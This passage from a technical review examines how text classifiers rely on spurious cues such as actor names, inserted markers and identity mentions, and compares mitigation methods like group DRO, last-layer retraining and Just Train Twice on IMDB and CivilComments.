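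This route explains much, but not all, of the effect. In one test, the name tied to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points compared with a random name. Copying only this route's outputs into the run with the random name reproduced 11.0 of those points.

Eshuijs and colleagues then switched the heads off, which reduced the ACAC from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on negative reviews with the misleading name rose by 30.2 points to 61.8%, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy fell by 8.3 and 13.9 points in the two groups where the name had helped. Negative reviews with the misleading name were still the worst group, about 11 points below the same reviews with their original names. The remaining effect is not surprising, because other heads can take over from those switched off.

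The same heads can also help identify natural cues. Eshuijs and colleagues scored each token by how much it contributed through these heads. In unaltered negative reviews, the highest-scoring tokens included the "10" in "4/10" and the end of "Tarantino". Numeric ratings like "4/10" are another way to form groups on IMDB.

Grunenwald and colleagues used ActorCorr to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that penalises a model for relying on patterns whose strength varies between parts of the training data. They inserted the names Freeman and Sandler at a 5% rate. The name always matched the label in one half of the training data and matched it 85% of the time in the other. Standard training reached 87.0% accuracy with the helpful name and 57.4% with the misleading one. With a strong IRM penalty, these figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell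 from 75.9% to 71.6%.

GPT-2 failed almost completely at a rate of 1%, but at 5% standard training still got more than half of the misleading cases right. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on a frozen DistilBERT, and they linked names to labels imperfectly. Either difference could explain the milder effect. They also point out a flaw in ACAC. If a misleading name lowers accuracy by 20 points on positive reviews and raises it by 20 on negative ones, ACAC is zero even though the name strongly affects the predictions. The lowest group accuracy would still reveal the problem.

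### A marker on every negative review

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) created the IMDB-marker dataset by inserting the same marker string at the start of every negative training review and no positive one. In the test set, half of the reviews with each label contain the marker, which makes four groups of equal size. They fine-tuned instruction-following language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that could already classify reviews.

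The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had an accuracy of about 0.51 after fine-tuning. Its accuracy was about 0.83 higher on the majority groups, where the marker points to the right label, than on the minority groups. The majority and minority groups each make up half of the test set, so these figures imply accuracies of about 0.925 and 0.095 respectively. The model had learned to predict the label mainly from the marker and made little use of the review.

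Sun and Troitskii try to remove such cues after training by compressing the change that fine-tuning made to the model. For each matrix of weights, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into a sum of simple components ordered by size, and add only the $k$ largest back to the original weights:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \widetilde{W} = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

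Here $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the component changes the output, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. Keeping all components gives the fine-tuned model, and keeping none gives the base model from before fine-tuning. No further training is necessary.

On IMDB-marker, accuracy rose as components were removed. With 5% of the components left, accuracy was 0.87, with a gap of about 0.04 between the majority groups (about 0.89) and the minority groups (about 0.85). The base model, which had not been trained on the marker, scored 0.88 with a gap of about zero. Compression helped here because it undid the fine-tuning, so keeping the base model would work just as well on this dataset.

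On CivilComments, the same model's accuracy stayed near 0.81 while the gap between majority and minority groups fell to about 30% of its original size. The test data are again balanced by group, so 0.81 is more like an average of the group accuracies than like the 92% average accuracies on the standard test set. If the majority and minority groups have equal weight, constant accuracy means the minority groups gained as much as the majority groups lost. For example, an initial gap of 20 points would shrink to 6, with the minority groups gaining 7 points and the majority groups losing 7.

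Sun and Troitskii attribute the difference between the two datasets to what the model learned during fine-tuning. On CivilComments, it learned about toxicity as well as the cue. They propose that the broadly useful changes end up in the largest components of the update and the response to the cue in the smaller ones, so removing the smaller ones reduces bias while losing little that is useful. On IMDB-marker, the marker alone predicts the label perfectly, so the whole update goes toward responding to it and there is nothing useful to keep. The reviews still contained their usual praise and criticism, but the model had little need to learn from them.

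Some of Sun and Troitskii's controls support the explanation. On CivilComments, keeping the smallest components or a random selection lost more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap, so the order of the components matters. But the sizes of the components look almost the same on all the datasets, including IMDB-marker, and they did not directly examine what the small components do. They acknowledge that part of the improvement on natural cues could come from a partial return to the base model.

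The abstract reports that the gap on CivilComments shrinks by up to a factor of five with a loss of less than two points of accuracy, but the detailed results show a reduction of at most 68% within that limit, or about a factor of three. The compression needs no group labels, but finding the best $k$ does, because it requires measuring the gap.

IMDB-marker is useful for checking whether a method can remove a known, dominant cue. Results on it are weak evidence of how the method would perform on ordinary reviews, where no word appears in every negative text and in no positive one. A score on it also depends on both how well the method removes the marker and how well the model could judge sentiment before fine-tuning.

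### Reviews rewritten to reverse the sentiment

A test can also avoid naming a cue. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to flip the sentiment of reviews from the dataset of Maas and colleagues. The workers had to keep the text coherent and change no more than necessary. One changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8. After checking the results, Kaushik and colleagues had 2,440 pairs, 488 of them for testing.

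Everything the worker leaves unchanged appears once with each label. If a horror film gets a bad review and the rewritten version praises it, the word "horror" points to the right label in one version and the wrong label in the other. In effect, each pair adds one example to a majority group and one to a minority group for every unchanged cue, including cues nobody has thought of.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, on the rewritten versions of those reviews, or on both. A support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, did badly when they met only one kind:

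| Training data | Classifier | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Original | Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Original | BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Rewritten | SVM | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both | SVM | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Both | BERT | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM was right on 80% of the original reviews, so if it had ignored the edits and given both versions the same label, it would have scored 20% on the rewritten ones. Its actual accuracy of 51%, though close to chance, shows that the edits changed many of its predictions but often didn't outweigh the rest of the text.

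To measure how well the unedited text predicts the label, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained classifiers on the rest. The SVM reached 57.8% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, so the remaining words carry a little information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%. Linear classifiers gave large weights to "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones, and also to ordinary words such as "my" and "minutes". When the classifiers were trained on both the original and edited reviews, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

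BERT's much smaller drop already suggested in 2019 that better pretraining reduces the problem on film reviews. Trained on 19,000 original reviews, it scored 93.2% on original test reviews and 88.3% on rewritten ones.

Rewriting introduces its own artefacts. BERT could tell original from rewritten reviews with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so part of a drop in accuracy on rewritten reviews may come from unfamiliar wording instead of a misleading cue. Workers told to change only what was necessary also made different edits. When two of them rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews.

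*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses rewritten texts only for testing. A contrast set is a test example plus one or more slightly edited versions, usually with a different label. Experts on the dataset write the edits without seeing a model's predictions, so that the set isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses. For IMDB, they made 488 sets with one edited review each. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. Humans scored 94.3% and 93.9% on a sample, so it is unlikely that the edited reviews are simply harder or badly written.

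Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. For BERT it was 77.8%, so 22.2% of sets had at least one error. That is almost exactly the sum of BERT's error rates on original reviews (6.2%) and edited ones (15.8%). If BERT did as well on the originals of these sets as on the test set in general, it hardly ever got both versions wrong, so in nearly all of the failed sets it gave the original and the edited review the same label.

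The result doesn't show what BERT relied on instead. It may have been an actor's name, a genre, or genuine praise that the editor left in and the model weighted too heavily. Finding a specific cue requires a test that changes only that cue, as ActorCorr does with names. Contrast sets can reveal a failure, but Gardner and colleagues stress that success on them doesn't establish that a model is right in general, because an editor can write only a few of the many possible variations of a review.

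## The case for training on labelled groups

Developers of a toxicity classifier usually know whom its errors are likely to harm. If they worry that it will flag harmless comments about Muslims, they can pay people to mark which training comments mention Muslims, and then train for worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy.

There is a strong case for training on labelled groups, because the labels let developers train for the worst-group performance they will later measure. Standard training minimises average loss, so low worst-group accuracy is unsurprising. A low worst-group loss also gives a guarantee, which Sagawa and colleagues build into their method. If a classifier's average loss is at most 0.4 on every group, it is at most 0.4 on any mixture of those groups. The share of comments about Muslims on a website could rise tenfold without pushing the average loss above 0.4, as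 long as the comments within each group stayed similar. With standard training, a low average loss may depend on the difficult groups staying rare. The finished classifier needs no group labels, because it reads only the text.

One objection to group labels is privacy, since a list of people by religion or sexual orientation is dangerous to keep. The labels on CivilComments are less intrusive because they record which groups a comment mentions. Koh and colleagues point out that this suits anonymous comments, where nobody knows the writer's background. The labels can still reveal something about writers. In one test comment, someone explains "as a Christian" why they will avoid certain businesses, so a "Christian" label on that comment effectively records the writer's religion. Developers can reduce the risk by storing the labels without user names.

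### Reweighting and subsampling by group

The simplest way to use group labels is to give every group the same total weight in training. With $n$ examples in $|G|$ groups, each example from group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{|G|\,n_g}.$$

If all groups in the four-group version of CivilComments get equal total weight in training, a toxic comment without an identity mention has a weight of 5.3 and a harmless comment without one has a weight of 0.45. Drawing equally from all the groups during training has the same effect on average.

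Subsampling achieves the same balance by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On CivilComments this leaves 50,924 of the 269,038 training comments, or 19%. Despite this loss of data, subsampling avoids a weakness of reweighting. A large network that trains for long enough can fit every example regardless of its weight, so the weights hardly matter. In the subsampled data, the identity mention no longer predicts the label, and longer training doesn't change that.

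### Group DRO

Equal weights need not lead to equal accuracy, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) therefore changes the weights during training, depending on which groups have the highest loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{g \in G} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g \in G} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

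where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. This is a minimax problem, in which the parameters change to lower the weighted loss while the weights change to raise it.

Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually. With all groups in the batch, one step of training has three parts:

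1. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Change the parameters by a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The first part gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36. Dividing each by their sum, 1.97, gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69, so the second group counts more than twice as much as the first in the gradient step. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give 0.17 and 0.83. Normally the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

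For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. They also prove that, for these losses, some fixed set of weights would lead to the same solution, although finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Neither result covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and they construct a non-convex example in which no fixed weights work. When they fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task where "never" suggests a contradiction, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 64.8% for sampling the groups equally. Equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

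### Why training has to stop early

Group DRO can lose its whole advantage if training goes on too long. BERT has enough parameters to fit nearly every training example. Once it has done so, the loss is close to zero on every group, so group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, has little left to reduce. The model then makes errors only on new texts.

Sagawa and colleagues observed this on MultiNLI. When they trained BERT until it fitted the data, group DRO classified at least 99% of every training group correctly, but its worst-group test accuracy was only 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for standard training. When they stopped after a few passes through the data, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for standard training, and its average accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

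A model that stops training early can't fit every example, so it does worse on some than on others. Standard training leaves accuracy low on the small, difficult groups, and group DRO prevents this. A strong penalty on large parameters also keeps a model from fitting every example, but in the same study it worked for the image classifiers and not for BERT, so early stopping is the more promising choice for text. Researchers usually pick the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they need group labels there too.

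### Choosing training groups when identities overlap

Group DRO assumes that each training example comes from one group. The 16 test groups of CivilComments don't fit this assumption, because a comment can mention several identities or none. Developers therefore have to divide the comments differently for training, so that every comment belongs to exactly one group.

Koh and colleagues tried three partitions. The first uses only the label, toxic or non-toxic. The second combines the label with whether the comment mentions Black people, because harmless comments that do so had the lowest accuracy of all harmless comments under the first partition. The third uses every combination of the label and the eight identities, which makes 2⁹ = 512 groups. These are the results for the first two on the 16 test groups of the WILDS version, averaged over five runs:

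| Method | Training groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | Label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | Label and Black | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | Label and Black | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO with 512 groups performed about as well as the other group DRO models. Its groups are the closest to the test groups, but they average only 525 training comments each, and rare combinations must have far fewer.

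Koh and colleagues also used the partition with Black mentions to test two methods designed for other kinds of change between training and test data. IRM, which penalises unstable patterns, reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, and CORAL, which makes the features of different groups statistically similar, reached 65.6%. Both methods build on reweighting but did no better than reweighting alone, so their penalties seem to have helped little.

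Every method in the table improves on standard training by at least ten points, but the differences between the methods are much smaller. The best group DRO result is 0.8 points above reweighting by label, and the standard error of that difference is about one point. Identity labels in training therefore added little beyond class balancing, and they did not help reweighting.

The accuracies for each identity suggest why. They come from group DRO with the label as the only training group:

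| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |

The lowest figure is 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. The average worst-group accuracy over the five runs is almost the same, 69.1%, so this group must have been the worst, or very close to it, in every run. Koh and colleagues chose their second partition to help a different group, harmless comments about Black people, but higher accuracy on that group can't raise the minimum while toxic comments about Christians remain at 69%. With the new partition, accuracy rose slightly on comments about Black people and fell on some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

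The table also shows that looking only at the lowest-scoring group can hide the opposite problem in another group. The model is best at catching abuse that mentions Black or White people, but it is also most likely to flag harmless comments about them as toxic. For comments that mention Christians, it is worst at catching abuse and least likely to flag harmless comments. A partition with all eight identities could in principle correct both problems, but the 512-group result gives no sign that it does here.

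### The loss of average accuracy

Group DRO's average accuracy is 90.2%, two points below standard training, which means about 2,700 more errors on the 133,782 test comments. Most of these are probably harmless comments flagged as toxic. Accuracy on toxic comments about other religions rose from 57.4% to 72.0%, and if it also rose on the other toxic comments, all the additional errors must be on harmless ones. Group DRO on labels alone flags 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people.

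This is awkward for a method meant to protect people from wrongful flagging. Its defenders can reply that standard training kept false alarms low by missing more than 40% of the abuse in its worst group, and that website operators who know how much harm each kind of error does can adjust the threshold afterwards. But in saying this they also concede that higher worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself mean fewer harmless comments are removed.

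### Scores that no longer match probabilities

Some websites act on the toxicity score itself, for example by sending uncertain comments to a moderator. These sites need calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of comments scored 0.8 are toxic. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared the calibration of standard training, group reweighting and group DRO. The study sampled 200,000 comments from CivilComments, used 160,000 for training and 20,000 for testing, and assigned each comment to the first identity it mentions.

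The calibration error below is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies across 15 score ranges. A low BPSN AUC suggests that the classifier flags harmless comments that mention a group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests that it misses abusive ones.

| | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, White | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
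| BNSP AUC, White | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Harmless White mentions scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Both methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities and lowered BNSP AUC for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it. AUC within each identity stayed about the same. The methods therefore ranked comments that mention an identity as less toxic, even when they were toxic, and did not separate toxic mentions from harmless ones any better.

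Reweighting itself causes some loss of calibration. In Surana's data, 8% of comments are toxic. Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, so a comment with a true probability of 10% would get a score of 56%. Developers could reverse a uniform shift like this with a formula, but the actual errors were less regular. Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about White people from 0.214 to 0.129 but pushed 10.4% of them above 0.9, compared with 0.5% under standard training. Temperature scaling, a common remedy that makes all scores more or less extreme by the same factor, did not help any of the three models.

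Group DRO does the most damage when a classifier is supposed to leave difficult cases to people. Under standard training, when Surana set aside the 30% of comments with the least certain scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Under group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments were set aside. For comments about White people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more under all three methods, however many comments were set aside, because many of the errors had confident scores.

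These results are a good reason to check calibration after group training, but they may make group DRO look worse than it is. In Surana's run, comments without an identity mention kept 83% of the group weight, so training put little emphasis on the identities it was supposed to protect. The study also used only one small model, and some test groups are tiny. Only 83 test comments mention Jewish people.

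### Refitting only the last layer

Annotation cost is the most practical objection to group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. Most comments in the original CivilComments data lack these labels, so Koh and colleagues suggest predicting them with a model and then running group DRO on the larger dataset.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs far fewer labels. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start with a model trained in the standard way. They freeze its encoder, all the layers before the last, which turns each input into a vector of features. They then subsample held-out, group-labelled examples to make the groups equal in size and fit a new last layer by logistic regression. For stability, they repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

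In BERT, DFR therefore changes only the small output layer. Developers who use the WILDS validation set need group labels for 45,180 comments instead of the 269,038 in the training set. With the four coarse groups, each balanced subset has roughly 8,500 comments, few enough for logistic regression to run quickly.

DFR can work only if the frozen features already contain the information the label depends on. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. When 95% of the training birds were on the matching background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised it to 93.7%. Even when every training bird was on the matching background, the same replacement raised it from 38.4% to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds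 but gave too much weight to the background.

The same idea helps explain how group DRO works. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained models with several methods, then applied DFR, which refits the last layer, to each. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. DFR removed group DRO's advantage, bringing standard training to 91.1% and group DRO to 90.0%. Across six datasets, including the four-group version of CivilComments, no group method was more than one or two points ahead of standard training after DFR.

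Two further results indicate that most of group DRO's gain comes from the last layer. DFR did not improve the best group DRO models on these benchmarks, except on one with satellite images from different years, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. DFR did improve group DRO models that had trained for too long, so overlong training seems to harm mainly how the last layer weights the features, while leaving the useful features in place. The comparison partly favours DFR because DFR fits parameters on validation data that most other methods use only to choose settings.

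On CivilComments, DFR does about as well as group DRO. For the WILDS version, Ravuru and Srivastava cite a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for DFR with human group labels, and Koh and colleagues' best group DRO result is 70.0%. This makes DFR more attractive for developers with a limited annotation budget.

Last-layer retraining still needs some group labels, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) emphasises, and it can improve accuracy on the worst group while reducing it on others. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a patch that correlates with the diagnosis. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly. The study therefore questions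 whether retraining the last layer removes every unwanted feature from the prediction.

### Newer methods and their margins

If the last layer were the whole problem, there would be little point in changing the features. Park and colleagues try to improve both with SCER, short for Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization. They keep group DRO's loss and add two terms based on the average feature vector of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different identities gives a spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The difference between groups with the same identity but different labels gives a core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The full loss is

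$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{group DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}.$$

Each added term measures how closely the last layer's weights align with one of the directions, multiplied by that direction's length. Training therefore makes the classifier less sensitive to differences between identities and more sensitive to differences between labels.

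Park and colleagues derive this loss from a simplified model in which the features follow normal distributions with the same spread in every group, and the minority groups are almost absent from training. In the usual case, where those groups do worst, the worst-group error is

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the spurious term is 1 and the core term is 3, the error is 16%. Removing the spurious term would reduce it to 7%. CivilComments is far from this extreme, since even the smallest of its four coarse groups has 12,731 training comments, so the formula motivates the method but says little about how much it should help there.

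The main CivilComments results use the 16 groups and the third version of the dataset, with 148,304 training examples. Except for SCER, the figures are from earlier papers:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 83.3% | 69.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% |
| Resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| LISA | 82.7% | 73.7% |
| SCER | 81.7% | 74.0% |

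SCER's worst-group accuracy is 3.4 points higher than group DRO's, but only 0.7 higher than resampling's and 0.3 higher than that of LISA, which trains on mixtures of pairs of examples. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between SCER and resampling is about 0.6 points. SCER has the lowest average accuracy in the table. Averages on this version of the dataset are not comparable with those on the WILDS version.

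On the four-group version, SCER's worst-group accuracy is 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for early-stopped group DRO. SCER's scores on the two versions differ by almost nine points, much more than the gap between SCER and group DRO on either version.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a far larger gain for LV-Group, an extension of group DRO that also allows for some test data that no mixture of the training groups would produce. Over 20 repetitions on the 16 groups of the WILDS version, LV-Group beat group DRO on both average and worst-group accuracy. Compared with standard training, its worst-group accuracy was 49.4 points higher and its average accuracy 6.3 points lower. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, standard training must have scored at most 50.6% on its worst group, compared with 56.0% in the runs of Koh and colleagues, so part of the gain reflects a weak baseline.

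All these methods rely on the crowd workers' toxicity labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests the effect of wrong labels. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell from 69.0% with the original labels to 57.6% with 10% label noise and 50.1% with 30%. Toxic comments are scarce, so even a little noise mislabels many harmless comments relative to the number of toxic ones. If 11.3% of comments are toxic, as in the WILDS training set, flipping 10% of all labels makes 47% of the comments labelled toxic harmless ones. Group DRO may then put increasing weight on groups whose loss is high because their labels are wrong. AFR, which uses group labels only for validation and weights individual examples by their loss, started lower, at 66.2%, but fell only to 63.3% with 30% noise. AFR also gives extra weight to the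 toxic class, so the scarcity of toxic comments can't be the only reason for group DRO's decline.

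## The case for finding the groups without labels

Group DRO and DFR can protect only the groups that someone has thought to label. On CivilComments, the labeled groups cover eight identities but not mental illness, so a classifier could flag many harmless comments about depression without any group score revealing it. Groups are even harder to label in film reviews, because almost any word can become a cue. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes a sentiment classifier that associates the word "performances" with praise. Someone listing misleading words would probably begin with actors and directors and might never think of "performances".

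An incomplete list of cues can also do harm. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect: making a model rely less on one cue makes it rely more on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests of only the corrected cue will miss this.

The alternative is to look for the problem in the classifier's own behaviour. A classifier that relies on a cue tends to misclassify examples from the minority groups. Developers can therefore use its training errors to find those groups, even if nobody has named the cue. They can also use attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction.

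Training data alone can't always show which cues are spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which features will stay reliable. Suppose a new slang word appears mostly in toxic comments. It may be an insult, which the classifier should use, or a name that members of a group call themselves and that often appears in attacks on them. The word counts could be identical in both cases. Methods that do without group labels therefore have to assume something about how spurious cues affect a model, and most still use a few labelled groups to choose their settings.

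### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use errors in the simplest possible way. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a first model in the standard way, but only for a short time.
2. Run it on the training examples and collect the ones it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Make a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
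4. Train a second model on the new set in the standard way.

The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Training of the first model has to stop early, before the model fits nearly every training example and leaves the error set almost empty. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues trained it for two passes through the data and set $\lambda$ to 6.

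In the Waterbirds photographs, waterbirds on land backgrounds make up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set, which contains 87.5% of all such training images. When Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit seems to depend on the mix of groups in the error set and little on the particular examples.

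These are the results on CivilComments, with the 16 groups of the WILDS version:

| Method | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| CVaR DRO | None | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| JTT | None | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Four coarse groups | 88.9% | 69.9% |

JTT raises worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points over standard training, compared with 12.5 for group DRO, and its average accuracy is 2.2 points higher than group DRO's. It needs a toxicity label for every training comment and group labels for the validation comments that Liu and colleagues used to tune its settings.

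The other two methods without group labels also emphasise difficult examples, but gain much less. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over whichever fixed fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. Liu and colleagues suspect that this constant reselection is a weakness. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the error set every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

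On CivilComments, however, the error set is quite different from what the argument about cues predicts. It contains 96.9% of the toxic training comments that mention Christians, and toxic comments about each of the other identities are also about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data. Since 11.3% of the training comments are toxic, that ratio would be about 8.8 if the error set contained only toxic comments. The first model had evidently learned to label almost every comment non-toxic.

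Harmless comments that mention Black people appear in JTT's error set at only 0.07 times their usual rate, although standard training classifies just 74.6% of such test comments correctly. A misleading identity cue should cause false alarms on these comments, but JTT gives extra weight to hardly any of them. Instead, it repeats nearly every toxic comment six times. By these figures, toxic comments make up about 42% of the second training set, so JTT comes close to weighting the two labels equally.

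### Disagreement between two models

Some of the comments a model gets wrong are difficult for reasons unrelated to any cue. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* proposes selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which instead looks for comments on which the finished model disagrees with a copy saved earlier in the same standard training run.

Both versions score a set of held-out comments that have no labels. SELF selects the comments on which the two versions' predicted probabilities differ most, and people label only these as toxic or non-toxic. On CivilComments, they label at most 500 of 22,590 comments. SELF then adjusts the finished model's last layer on the selected comments, sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

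A simplified model of the last layer shows why disagreement could reveal minority groups. Suppose a comment's score is

$$f(x) = \alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x) + \beta\,\phi_{\text{cue}}(x),$$

where $\phi_{\text{core}}$ is the genuine evidence, $\phi_{\text{cue}}$ is the evidence from the cue, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. The two versions share the same features and the same total weight $\alpha + \beta$, but divide it differently. Their scores then differ by

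$$|\beta_{\text{finished}} - \beta_{\text{early}}| \cdot |\phi_{\text{core}}(x) - \phi_{\text{cue}}(x)|.$$

In a minority group the cue contradicts the genuine evidence, so the two have opposite signs and the second factor is large. For example, let the genuine evidence have strength 1 and the cue strength 0.6, and let $\beta$ be 0.5 in the finished model and 0.3 in the early one. If the cue agrees with the evidence, the finished model's score is 0.80 and the early model's is 0.88, a difference of 0.08. If the cue contradicts the evidence, the scores are 0.20 and 0.52, a difference of 0.32.

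The result holds whichever version of the model relies more on the cue. This matters on CivilComments because worst-group accuracy fell during standard training, whereas JTT is based on the assumption that a model relies on cues most at the start.

On the four-group version of CivilComments, SELF had an average accuracy of 87.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%. Standard training had 92.0% and 63.8%, and DFR, which uses group labels, had 87.5% and 81.8%. These figures are not comparable with the 16-group results for JTT. Like JTT, SELF needs toxicity labels for the original training data and a small set of group labels for choosing settings.

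The same study also tried other ways of selecting the comments. The last column below gives the accuracy on the selected comments themselves, after the adjustment:

| Comments selected | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the selected comments |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by the finished model | 62.7% | 0.4% |
| Misclassified by the early version | 65.8% | 1.1% |
| Predictions change when parts of the last layer are switched off | 69.9% | 50.9% |
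| Finished and early versions disagree | 79.1% | 58.1% |
| Random | 80.5% | 91.1% |

Training the last layer on the comments that the finished model misclassified failed almost completely. The layer still got about 99% of them wrong, which suggests that they were too difficult to learn without changing the underlying features. About half of these comments came from the worst group, toxic comments that mention an identity, compared with a quarter of those selected by disagreement, so a shortage of worst-group examples does not explain the failure.

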